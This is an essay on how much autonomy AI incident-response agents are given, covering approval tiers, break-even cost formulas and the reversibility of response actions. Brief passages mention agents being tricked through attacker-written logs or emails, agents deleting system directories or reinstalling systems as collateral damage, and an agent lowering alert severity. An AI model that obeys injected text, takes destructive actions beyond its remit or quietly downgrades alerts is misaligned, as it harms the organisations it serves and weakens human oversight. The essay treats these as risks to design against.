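# When AI agents may contain and repair incidents without approval, and how their actions are rolled back

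## Incident response and the range from AI assistance to full autonomy

Incident response means stopping a cyberattack or system failure, repairing the damage and restoring service. The incident may be a thief reading company mail through an employee's account, a program that encrypts an office's files for ransom, or a faulty update that takes a website offline. People have done most of this work, using software for alerts and routine steps, but AI systems now do parts of it. Some only collect evidence for a human analyst, while others disconnect machines or suspend accounts before anyone has looked at the case.

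A response agent is a system that investigates an incident, chooses response actions, usually with a large language model, and can carry them out through software tools. A response action is a single change to a computer system, such as suspending an account. An organisation that installs a response agent has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval, and that is easier to think about with knowledge of how an incident usually unfolds.

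### From detection to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the response itself into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of preparation, response and then review. Incidents were fairly rare then and usually ended within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and an organisation can't wait that long to use what it has learned.

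Detection starts from records of what users and machines do, such as logins, file changes and network connections. Slack collects billions of these events a day, according to its *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*. That is too many for people to read, so software filters them down to alerts. The alerts go to a security operations centre, the in-house or hired team that watches for attacks and begins the response. Many alerts come from endpoint detection and response tools, which run on laptops and servers, record what programs do there, and can cut a machine off from the network on command.

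Someone then has to investigate whether the incident is real and, if so, what happened, in what order, and how far it has spread. Nelson and colleagues count the size of an incident among the hardest things to establish, and they warn that a superficial search may leave the attacker active on machines that nobody checked.

Containment limits an incident's spread, for example by isolating a machine or suspending an account. Remediation removes the cause and repairs the effects. NIST has no single remediation phase and divides this work between eradication and recovery. Eradication includes deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and closing the hole that let the attacker in. Recovery includes rebuilding servers, installing patches, changing passwords, restoring data from clean backups and confirming that everything works again. The phases overlap considerably in practice.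 Recovery can begin while the response is still going on, and a team that finds a second infected server in week two goes back to containment.

### Scripts and agents

A playbook is a response procedure written in advance. Nelson and colleagues mean steps for people to follow, but many organisations also run playbooks as software, using security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) products, which pass instructions between security tools. A scripted playbook for suspicious logins might suspend an account if the login comes from a country the employee has never logged in from and their travel calendar is empty. It would do so whether the login came from a thief or from an employee who forgot to enter a trip.

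An agent handling that alert would also check the calendar. If it was empty, the agent might check whether the company had issued the laptop, then whether the account had done anything odd since the login, with each finding determining the next step. *Agentic Frameworks*, a paper from the security vendor Elastic, makes roughly the same distinction between scripts, which suit well-defined, repetitive tasks but handle nuance badly, and agents, which interpret the context and choose their tools accordingly. The distinction is fair, but this flexibility also makes agents harder to predict. Engineers can't read an agent to learn what it will do, as they can with a script, so their confidence in it has to come from testing and from limits on what it can access.

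AI agents can also work with existing orchestration workflows. At the software company Salesforce, the triage agent works out which data it needs and the workflows fetch it, because raw logs are often too large to load whole into the agent's memory. This arrangement lets an organisation control what an agent can reach by choosing which workflows it may call.

Automatic action without approval is much older than AI agents. Antivirus programs have quarantined files on their own for decades. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider several kinds of automatic containment, including moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others), and letting an internet provider act against a flood of hostile traffic. Their only firm recommendation on this point is that human responders keep the ability to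 choose containment actions manually. A response agent is new because it chooses the action itself, so the first question in judging one is how well it chooses, before whether automatic action is acceptable at all.

### One alert, four authorisation tiers

In a hypothetical case, someone logs in at 2:10 a.m. to the account of Maria, an accountant in Lisbon, using the correct password but from a country where she has never worked. Ten minutes later, the account sets up a rule that forwards her mail to an outside address. Maria may be travelling and may have a reason for the rule, but account theft is more likely. The obvious way to contain the incident is to end the session and suspend the account.

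An authorisation tier is the rule that governs one class of action, here suspending an employee's account. The four tiers differ in what happens after the agent investigates. In every tier, the agent pulls the login history, checks the device, finds the forwarding rule and looks for other accounts in use from the same address.

| Tier | Who decides | Who suspends the account | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
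| Advise | The analyst | The analyst | The analyst, by doing nothing |
| Act after approval | The analyst | The agent | The analyst, by refusing or not answering |
| Act after a delay | The agent, unless someone objects | The agent | Anyone who receives the notice, until time runs out |
| Act and report | The agent, under a rule that people set earlier | The agent | Nobody beforehand; the analyst can reverse it later |

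Under the advise tier, Maria's account stays open until an analyst reads the agent's findings and acts on them. The design-software company Figma works largely this way. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* describes agents that search past alerts and query audit logs from cloud providers, the login service and the code repository, along with more than 100 other sources. They can also draft code fixes for an engineer to review. Figma's team now resolves complex alerts about 70% faster. Pages, the urgent messages sent to the on-call engineer, fell by 20% because the system lowered the severity of some alerts. That is hard to call assistance, because an alert's severity affects who sees it and when. If the agent had lowered the severity of the alert about Maria's login, the thief would have kept access to her account until morning.

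When the rule is to act after approval, the agent prepares the suspension and waits for an analyst to approve it. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, uses this tier for any irreversible action. Jessurun and Franklin (2026) explain in *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* that the agent posts a risk report in the team's chat with two buttons, Proceed and Cancel. The chat software handles the click without involving the language model, so the model can't approve its own action. The suspension still has to wait if the analyst is asleep at ten past two, and an analyst who is awake will probably decide based on a summary that the agent wrote.

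With a delay, the agent announces that it will suspend the account in, say, ten minutes, and does so unless somebody objects. This gives the thief ten more minutes, which may matter a great deal in a fast attack. The notice also has to go through a channel that the suspect account can't reach. Maria knows better than anyone whether she is abroad, but if the notice goes to her mailbox, a thief who controls it could read the warning and cancel the suspension.

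In the act-and-report tier, the agent suspends the account at once and tells the team afterwards. If Maria was only travelling, she can't work until someone restores her access. TRM Labs gives its agent this freedom for one modest action, closing alerts. The agent closes 17% of incoming security alerts by itself, when the pattern is familiar and the risk is low, and passes the rest to people with the evidence attached. Closing an alert changes nothing on any machine, and Jessurun and Franklin call it the lightest form of autonomy. But closing Maria's alert by mistake would do more harm than suspending her account by mistake, and nobody would call to report the error.

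In fully agentic response, the agent chooses and executes actions within limits that people set beforehand, without human approval in each case. An agent that acts and then reports clearly qualifies. An agent that announces an action and proceeds after a delay unless someone objects should also count, because an unanswered message is not approval, though a team that reliably reads its notices can still veto the action.

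### How the tiers relate to older scales

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, use a scale with five levels:

- Level 0, static inference: one request, one response.
- Level 1, assistive: the system follows explicit instructions in a single step.
- Level 2, tool-assisted: it uses tools, but by preset logic.
- Level 3, adaptive or semi-agentic: it plans, acts and reviews its own progress with little oversight.
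- Level 4, fully agentic: it plans, acts and learns continuously on open-ended problems.

The survey's authors rate the security risk as minimal at the bottom and very high at the top, where behaviour becomes hard to audit.

These levels do not correspond to the tiers. Lazer and colleagues grade what a system can do, while a tier records what an organisation permits for one class of action. An agent that plans its own investigation belongs around Level 3 even if it may only write a recommendation at the end. A scripted playbook that suspends accounts immediately has complete authority over that step but sits no higher than Level 2. The phrase "fully agentic" also has different meanings in the two schemes. For Lazer and colleagues it implies continuous learning, but under the tiers an agent that never learns, and may take only three actions, can still respond without approval. TRM Labs deliberately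 separates learning from the authority to act. Its agent drafts new procedures from earlier cases, and people review each draft before it enters the agent's reference library.

The five levels are therefore of limited help in deciding permissions. They are a useful guide to how hard an agent will be to predict, but how much damage a bad prediction can do depends on the tools and the tier. A capable agent with read-only access is less dangerous to a production database than a crude script with an administrator's password.

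A closer precedent for the tiers is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which aims to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It starts from a ten-level scale that Sheridan had earlier devised with William Verplank. The scale's middle levels nearly match the tiers: the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the human approves, allows the human a limited time to veto it, or acts and then informs the human. The paper's own contribution was to divide a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying out the action) and allow each its own level of automation. In Maria's case, the first two stages could run without a human while an analyst decided whether to suspend her.

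### Why autonomy belongs to the action

A response agent needs a separate autonomy rating for each kind of action, because a single rating would be too strict for some actions or too loose for others. Suppose one agent serves a whole company. It may search logs without approval, since a needless search uses little more than computing time, though the agent needs to take some care about where it posts what it finds. It may also isolate an employee's laptop without approval, because a mistake would interrupt only one person's work and the tool that isolated the laptop can reconnect it. But it must ask before shutting down the customer database, even if it concludes that an attacker has reached it, because every customer would lose service at once and a bad shutdown may not be easy to undo.

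Tiers of autonomy for AI agents extend a practice that security teams have long applied to their own staff. Nelson and colleagues advise that an incident response policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as rebuilding a critical service. For example, a junior analyst can isolate a laptop at night but still need approval to act on a database.

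TRM Labs gives its agent different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. The agent has 56 tools, but it can use only about 25 of them in the security alerts channel, mostly for reading. It answers questions from staff directly. It approves other people's infrastructure changes when they fit a few narrow patterns, such as a change that only reformats a file or one that adds read-only access outside the live environment. It sends deletions and anything that affects the live environment to a human. It also writes security patches and submits them for review, but never merges them itself.

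In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes a similar split at a much larger company. AI examines almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person does. The company increasingly connects those detections to what he calls "bounded automated responses", while people keep the decisions with the highest impact. How much the AI may do without approval depends on where those bounds are set, and "highest impact" doesn't settle that for the many actions of moderate impact.

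### Incidents with and without an opponent

Incident response also covers failures that nobody intended. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) defines it as keeping systems resilient through security or reliability failures. The system it presents handles a further case, in which an AI agent repairs harm it has just caused. The same phases apply well enough to unintended failures. When a cloud service slows down after a bad update, someone still has to detect the fault, limit it, fix it and confirm the recovery, and an agent can do each of these under any of the four tiers.

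Unlike a bad update, a security incident involves an opponent who adapts to the response. The thief in Maria's account sees the session end, concludes that the company has noticed, and may switch to a second account that the investigation missed or hurry to copy files. Suspending one account quickly is good containment if the thief has only that one, but it may warn a thief who has three.

Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring normal operations quickly and watching the attacker long enough to learn how far the intrusion goes. Some organisations divert an attacker into a sealed-off environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues tell them to consult their lawyers first, and warn that the delay is dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. An agent with permission to contain incidents immediately will always favour speed unless its instructions provide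 for watching the attacker first.

After an intrusion, responders also can't assume that the earlier state was good. Going back to the previous version usually fixes a bad update, but here that version may still contain the weakness that let the attacker in, or a backdoor the attacker planted weeks earlier. Nelson and colleagues therefore want responders to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. They say responders may need to replace the hardware if the attacker is highly sophisticated and some of the methods used remain unknown.

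Results from reliability work therefore need some care when used in arguments about security. An agent that has restored a thousand broken cloud services has shown that it can diagnose a fault and return a system to working order. Those skills matter in both settings, but the repairs did not test the agent against an attacker trying to regain access.

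## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrong action

Waiting for approval usually does more harm in a security incident than in an ordinary failure, because the attacker can use the time. For Maria's account, whether the agent should suspend it before an analyst reviews the case depends on how likely theft is, and on how harmful it would be to leave a thief in the account or to lock her out by mistake.

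### How fast attacks move

Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, the time between first access and the first move onto another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security, reported an average of 29 minutes for profit-seeking criminals in 2025. That was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

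Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to theft "in the fastest cases". According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, this figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. At least three-quarters of the intrusions were therefore slower. If the alert came early, an analyst who answered within ten minutes would still be in time for most of them, but one who was asleep would not.

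Both companies sell fast response, and their figures cover only the cases they saw. Unit 42, the incident response team at Palo Alto Networks, counted major incidents, so its sample probably leaves out most intrusions that defenders stopped early.

The Unit 42 cases also end in September 2025, before attackers had the AI frameworks that spread in the second half of 2026. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source program whose agents carry out an intrusion from a goal in ordinary language. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) gives the same figure for a campaign against hundreds of organisations, but both agencies seem to rely on Microsoft's reporting, so the two reports probably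 repeat one observation. The three-hour figure also can't be compared directly with the 29 minutes, because it includes time before the attacker got in.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a case from Argentina that gives a better idea of how fast an attacker can move inside a network. CrowdStrike found that an attacking agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a healthcare organisation's defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that controls logins for the whole network. A reviewer who had to approve each countermeasure separately would have struggled to keep up.

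Sophos' *Nowhere, man*, another vendor's annual report, concludes that AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sees a fundamental change, but notes that humans still choose the targets and that none of the individual techniques are new. For now, much of this activity is noisy enough for a skilled team to detect, though the Centre expects that to change.

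The speed evidence is a good reason to let an agent act when no reviewer is likely to answer in time, but it does not settle which actions the agent should take. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) recommends that organisations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, then have staff review the activity. It also recommends investigating suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned an address to a harmless customer. Both recommendations seem right, and comparing expected losses helps explain why.

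### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real. Let *D* be the extra damage an attacker does while the agent waits for a reliable reviewer, and *C* the cost of taking the action when nothing was wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Alert is real | Alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | *C* |
| Wait for the reviewer | *D* | 0 |

The value for acting on a real alert is zero because the comparison leaves out disruption that would happen either way. Isolating a stolen laptop interrupts somebody's work, but the reviewer would have ordered the same isolation a little later.

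The expected cost of waiting is *pD*, and the expected cost of acting now is (1 − *p*)*C*. The agent should therefore act now if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which acting and waiting cost the same on average. It depends only on the ratio of *C* to *D*. If a wrong action costs a fifth as much as the delay, the break-even probability is one in six, whether the costs are in the hundreds or millions of dollars.

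*D* covers only the harm done between the moment the agent could have acted and the moment the reviewer does, and it is easy to overestimate. *Agentra* (Patel, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a research design for a response agent, cites IBM's average of $10.22 million for a data breach in the United States. Using that figure for *D* would justify nearly any automatic action. But if the reviewer answers in five minutes and the attacker does nothing in that time, *D* is zero, however bad the breach might have become by the following week.

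*C* has two parts:

*C* = (hourly disruption × hours to undo) + (chance that the undo fails × resulting loss).

The hours of disruption have to include the time before anyone notices the mistake. Reconnecting a wrongly disconnected laptop may take a minute, but if its owner first waits an hour in the help desk's queue, the disruption lasts just over an hour.

### A laptop and a payment server

Suppose an agent suspects that an attacker controls an employee's laptop. If the agent is wrong, isolating the laptop costs $100 an hour in lost work, and the help desk takes an hour to reconnect it. There is also a 1% chance that the reversal fails and the company loses $10,000, perhaps because the employee misses a deadline. *C* is then $100 for the lost hour plus 1% of $10,000, or $200.

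Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack spreads while the agent waits, and that a spread would cost $50,000. Then *D* is $5,000 and the break-even probability is 200 / 5,200, or about 4%, so the agent should isolate the laptop even if it thinks the alert is probably false.

The 4% break-even probability depends on the length of the wait. If a longer wait raises the chance of a spread to 40%, *D* becomes $20,000 and the break-even probability falls to about 1%. Waits may well be getting longer for organisations that depend on outside help. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) cites a Reuters report that response firms saw 30% to 100% more breaches over a month than a year before. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend when the firms that Greg Davison called on behalf of attacked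 companies were at capacity. A company with its own night shift is less affected by such shortages.

Now suppose the suspect machine is a server that processes customers' payments. Shutting it down costs $40,000 an hour and takes two hours to undo. There is also a 2% chance that the server does not return to normal service, which would cost $1 million. *C* is therefore $80,000 + $20,000, or $100,000. If *D* is $50,000, the break-even probability is about 67%. An agent that estimates a 50% chance of an attack should isolate the laptop but call someone before shutting down the server.

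A faster or safer undo lowers the threshold:

| Action | *C* | *D* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate laptop, 6 minutes to undo | $110 | $5,000 | 2% |
| Isolate laptop, 1 hour to undo | $200 | $5,000 | 4% |
| Isolate laptop, 8 hours to undo | $900 | $5,000 | 15% |
| Shut down payment server, 2 hours to undo | $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| Same, 15 minutes to undo | $30,000 | $50,000 | 38% |
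| Same, 15 minutes, and a 0.5% chance that the undo fails | $15,000 | $50,000 | 23% |

Even if engineers could restart the payment server instantly, the 2% chance of a failed restart would keep *C* at $20,000 and the break-even probability at about 29%. Once an undo is already fast, making it more reliable is more useful than making it faster.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

Many alerts fall short of the 4% threshold, even when the detector seems very good. Suppose a company records 100,000 logins a day and thieves make ten of them. Its detector flags 99% of the thieves' logins and 1% of the honest ones, so it produces about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones. Any given alert therefore has about a 1% chance of being real, which is too low even to justify isolating the laptop.

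The problem is that attacks are rare, so even a small error rate across a huge number of honest logins produces many false alerts. An agent can help by investigating them. If it clears 90% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, about nine real and 100 false alerts remain, and *p* rises to nearly 9%. That is enough for the laptop but not for the payment server, which needs 67%. To reach that, the agent would have to clear all but about five of the 1,000 false alerts, even though all of them looked enough like attacks to trigger the detector.

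Actual alert queues can be nearly as lopsided. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), 5.8% of AI-related security alerts were genuine risks and 94.1% were noise. Taken literally, 5.8% is just above the laptop's threshold, so an agent should isolate a laptop on every such alert. It would then isolate about 16 laptops needlessly for each real case, at a cost of $3,200 to avoid $5,000 of damage. I'd expect

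 the owners of those 16 laptops to press for switching the agent off, and *C* leaves that cost out.

An agent's precision in testing also depends on the share of test events that are malicious. Patel and colleagues evaluated their system on 120 events, 58 of them malicious. If an agent caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless events, 94% of its detections on that mix would be correct. In a queue where 5.8% of alerts are genuine, only about 53% would be. That is plenty for isolating a laptop but not enough for shutting down the payment server. An organisation therefore has to measure an agent's precision on its own alerts.

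### Fallible reviewers and guessed costs

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the payment server's reviewer dismisses one real attack in ten, at a further cost of $500,000 each time, and approves one needless shutdown in twenty. Waiting now costs $100,000 on average when the attack is real and $5,000 when it isn't. The break-even probability drops from 67% to about 49%.

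So a weak reviewer strengthens the case for acting first, though perhaps by less than this. If the same person checks the shutdown afterwards and can reverse it, they may put a compromised server back online, which would remove most of the advantage of acting first. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is also likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

The costs are a bigger difficulty, since an estimate of *D* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That puts the break-even probability anywhere from 0.4% to 29% for the laptop and from 17% to 95% for the payment server. The rule still helps if *p* lies outside the range. An agent with good grounds for a probability of 60% should isolate the laptop under any of these estimates, but for the server the answer depends on which estimate is right, which is a good reason to ask a human.

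Sometimes the organisation doesn't know *C* either. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a point from Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas that whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. An agent would face the same problem and might not realise it. Someone who knows the plant needs to decide in advance what can be disconnected. The result may be a list of machines the agent must never touch, because a dollar figure is a poor measure of the harm from losing a town's water.

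### One mistake on many machines

Average losses are a reasonable guide when mistakes are small and unrelated. If an agent wrongly isolates one laptop on Monday and another on Thursday, each error costs about $200, and the company can absorb both. But a faulty detection rule can cause many errors at once. For example, an update could make the agent mistake a common program for an attack and isolate 5,000 laptops in a few minutes.

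At $200 each, the bill would be $1 million, but the help desk can't reconnect 5,000 laptops in an hour. If it manages 50 an hour, the job takes 100 hours and the average laptop is offline for 50 of them. The lost work alone comes to $25 million, and the break-even probability for each laptop is about 50% instead of 4%. A tool that can reconnect all the laptops at once would avoid most of this cost, if it still works while they are isolated.

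A company may also be unable to survive a loss that looks acceptable when spread over ten years. It therefore makes sense to limit how many machines an agent can isolate without approval, even where each isolation passes the test. The drawback is that a real attack can also hit thousands of machines at once, and the agent would then have to stop and ask for approval when delay is most harmful.

### From a single choice to a series of decisions

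Researchers were comparing these losses long before language models. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Wenke Lee and colleagues, 2002) weighs the damage from an intrusion against the cost of responding to it. *A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (Natalia Stakhanova and colleagues, 2007) applies a similar comparison to responses that start before an attack has finished, when the system can't yet confirm that the activity is an attack.

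The break-even rule compares only two choices, a full shutdown and waiting. Suppose the agent could also block the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses, which prevents 80% of the extra damage and costs $5,000 if the alert is false. Blocking is better than waiting once *p* passes about 11%. A full shutdown is then the best choice only above about 90%, compared with 67% when the only alternative was waiting. An agent with a few mild actions available should therefore require a higher probability before it uses a drastic one.

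The agent can also wait two minutes, look at new evidence and decide again. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) models this repeated choice for a service that runs on several copies of a server, called replicas. At each step, the controller either restarts a replica with a new operating system or leaves it alone. It can't directly observe which replicas are faulty, so it keeps a probability for each possible combination of faults and updates them as alerts arrive. This is called a partially observable Markov decision problem.

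The model assigns a cost of 1 to a needless restart and a fixed cost, η, to each step in which a faulty replica is left alone. It adds a third cost whenever more replicas are faulty or restarting than the service can tolerate. For one replica and one step, ignoring the third cost, a restart is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 1 / (1 + η). This is the break-even formula again, with *C* equal to 1 and *D* equal to η.

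Looking further ahead gives reasons both to wait and to act. Waiting brings another round of alerts, which may show that the replica is healthy. But a fault left alone makes faults in linked replicas more likely, for instance because they run the same operating system and share its weaknesses. If a healthy replica has a 2% chance of failing at each step, three faulty linked replicas raise that to 8%. Earlier work by Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler treated failures as independent, which makes the calculation easier but misses this effect. The penalty for having too many replicas out at once also partly addresses the 5,000-laptop problem, because the penalty for one more restart depends on how many others are under way.

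Computing an exact solution is infeasible for large systems because the number of possible combinations doubles with each replica. Hammar and Li's approximation starts from a simple policy, such as restarting every replica at regular intervals. It then simulates the results of each available choice and picks the one with the lowest cost. In the basic version, the replicas' controllers choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. Another version lets them choose in parallel, using signals computed beforehand. In experiments that included simulations and a physical testbed, the method handled up to 70 replicas and had a lower cost than the recovery policies now in common use.

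Two of its assumptions are hard to apply to a response agent built on a language model. The first is that a restart always returns the replica to health. A real server may come back with the attacker's backdoor still in place, or not come back at all. The second is that the controllers can crash but nobody can tamper with them to make them choose wrongly. This can't be guaranteed for an agent that reads logs and emails an attacker can write to.

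## Sorting response actions by reach, importance and reversibility

Most organisations cannot put a dollar figure on every mistake an agent might make, the way the laptop and payment-server examples did, but they can sort the agent's actions by what makes a mistake expensive. An action's blast radius is the set of users, machines and services it can affect if it is wrong. The blast radius and the importance of those systems determine what an hour of disruption costs. Reversibility covers how fully and quickly someone can undo the action, and who has to do it. It determines how long the disruption lasts and whether part of the loss is permanent.

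This sorting has to happen before an incident. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), the US government's procedures for its civilian agencies, lists developing and testing containment and eradication actions as part of preparation.

### Listing what an agent could do

A list of tools is a poor starting point for sorting response actions, because a tool's name may not show much of what the tool allows. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a script that suspends a cloud identity, which may belong to a person or a program. The script needs permission to create and delete access keys and to switch off a user's second login factor. An agent that can only start the script can suspend and restore identities, but if the agent holds those permissions directly, an attacker who tricks it could get a working key.

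Remote command lines allow an even broader range of actions. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a "live response" feature that opens a remote command line on a suspect machine and runs scripts there. An agent with this feature can do almost anything to the machine, so the organisation should rate the feature by the worst action it allows.

Even a narrow action can contain a risky step. Another AWS script isolates a cloud server by first replacing its network rules with a temporary set that admits all incoming traffic, then swapping in a restrictive set. If the script stopped between these steps, the server could be more exposed than before.

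Each line of the inventory should pair an action with a kind of target, so that isolating a laptop and isolating a database server get separate ratings even if the agent uses the same command for both. Estimating an action's reach requires knowing what depends on the target. Microsoft warns, for example, that isolating a server that runs its Hyper-V software also cuts off every virtual machine on it.

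This knowledge is better kept outside the language model. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) points out that a mid-sized company's network can have tens of thousands of machines and over a million recurring connections a day. That is too much to fit in a prompt, and the model's answers about whatever is left out are guesses. The paper's system stores logins in a graph database and retrieves the machines within two links of the suspicious activity. It uses the graph for investigation, but the same records could show which machines would be affected if a server went offline.

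Login records say less about importance. As at the small water utility, someone who knows the system has to supply that rating.

Ratings for reach, importance and reversibility are more useful kept separate, with the worst one able to stop an action by itself, than added together. If each property is scored from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst, wiping one unimportant laptop might score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and blocking an obscure internet address for the whole company might also score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Yet the company can remove the block in seconds, but can't recover the laptop's files without a copy.

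### Twelve common response actions

The table assumes an ordinary target and an action that turns out to be a mistake. It leaves out importance, which depends on the particular system.

| Action | Usual blast radius | What a mistake costs | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Everyone who uses services there | Access to those services | Deleting the rule |
| Quarantine an email | Sender and recipients | Delay, perhaps a missed deadline | Releasing the message, which arrives late |
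| Isolate a laptop | One person | Hours of work | Releasing it remotely, or running a script on it if it doesn't respond |
| End a user's sessions | One person | Unsaved work | A new login, which doesn't recover the work |
| Suspend an employee's account | One person, in every system that uses the login | Hours of work | Re-enabling the account and checking its permissions |
| Suspend a service account | Every program that logs in with it | Failed jobs and orders | Re-enabling it, then rerunning what failed |
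| Block access to shared storage | Every application that uses it | Interrupted services | Restoring the saved access settings |
| Replace a password or key | Every person and program that holds the old one | Failed logins | Distributing the new one, since the old one may be stolen |
| Install a patch | All users of the system | An outage if the patch is faulty | Removing the patch, which reopens the security hole |
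| Fail over to a standby server | All users of the service | Recent data, if the standby was behind | Copying new data back and switching again |
| Restore a backup | All users of the data | Everything written since the backup | A copy of the data from just before the restore |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | The machine's users | Local files and evidence | A full copy of the disk, without which the loss is permanent |

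The first seven actions are mainly containment and the last five mainly remediation. Undoing the remediation actions is generally harder.

### Why containment is usually easier to undo

Containment mostly adds a restriction without changing its target. For example, AWS's script for suspending an identity saves the identity's settings, disables its keys and attaches a rule that denies access. The script's restore mode tries to reverse these steps. Remediation changes the target itself, as when a patch replaces program files or a restored backup overwrites newer data.

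Reversing remediation can also bring back the weakness it removed. AWS strongly advises against reactivating an access key that may have been stolen, even when a customer restores the rest of the identity.

It therefore makes sense to contain first and repair later, even when the agent is fairly sure of its diagnosis. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *Revisable by Design* that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with a later instruction, no planning method can fully satisfy that instruction. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice. If an analyst later learns that Maria's laptop was clean, a colleague can release it from isolation but can't undo a wipe.

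Agents don't always follow that order. The scoring guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists examples of collateral damage, such as reinstalling the operating system without trying to isolate the threat, or deleting a whole directory of system programs to remove one compromised file.

A wipe also destroys evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from five countries, lists acting on affected systems before responders have saved their data as a common mistake. The contents of a machine's memory can disappear, along with any record of what the attacker was running. Without that evidence, the company may rebuild the machine with the same hole the attacker used. The advisory also warns that early action can tip off an attacker, who may hide their tracks or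 set off ransomware. Containment can tip off the attacker too, and rolling it back doesn't reverse that.

Containment can be very disruptive when many other systems depend on the target. A domain controller checks logins for a Windows network, so isolating one can stop a business. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes how Microsoft's product blocks only the network functions that an attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running. Customers can also exempt a device or account from automatic containment, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because it weakens the protection. Partial containment seems better than an exemption where it is available, since an attacker who controls a domain controller can reach much of the network.

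Disabling a service account, which one program uses to log in to another, is a less obvious case. Someone can re-enable the account in a minute, but staff will still be unpaid if the overnight payroll run failed while it was disabled. AWS warns that suspending an identity can disrupt every application that depends on it, and that the restore can fail and leave the identity's settings inconsistent.

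Some laptops are also hard to release from isolation. Microsoft says that machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation, and recommends selective isolation, which leaves chosen connections open. An organisation that relies on proxies therefore can't count on undoing isolation within a minute.

Microsoft now isolates workstations without approval, and the isolation lifts by itself after a limited time. Microsoft says the system acts only on high-confidence verdicts, at a threshold it keeps at 99% precision. If that figure holds on a customer's own alerts, it is far above the 67% break-even probability for the payment server in the earlier example. Yet the feature covers only workstations. Servers may be excluded simply because it is new, but one needless isolation in a hundred is also much easier to accept on a workstation than on a server the whole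 company uses.

### Five reversibility classes

A table like the one above is useful to people, but software needs labels it can check before each action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes and a suggested policy for each:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
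| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
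| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A tool that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that records every detail of a deleted account would meet only the first condition if the agent couldn't recreate the account.

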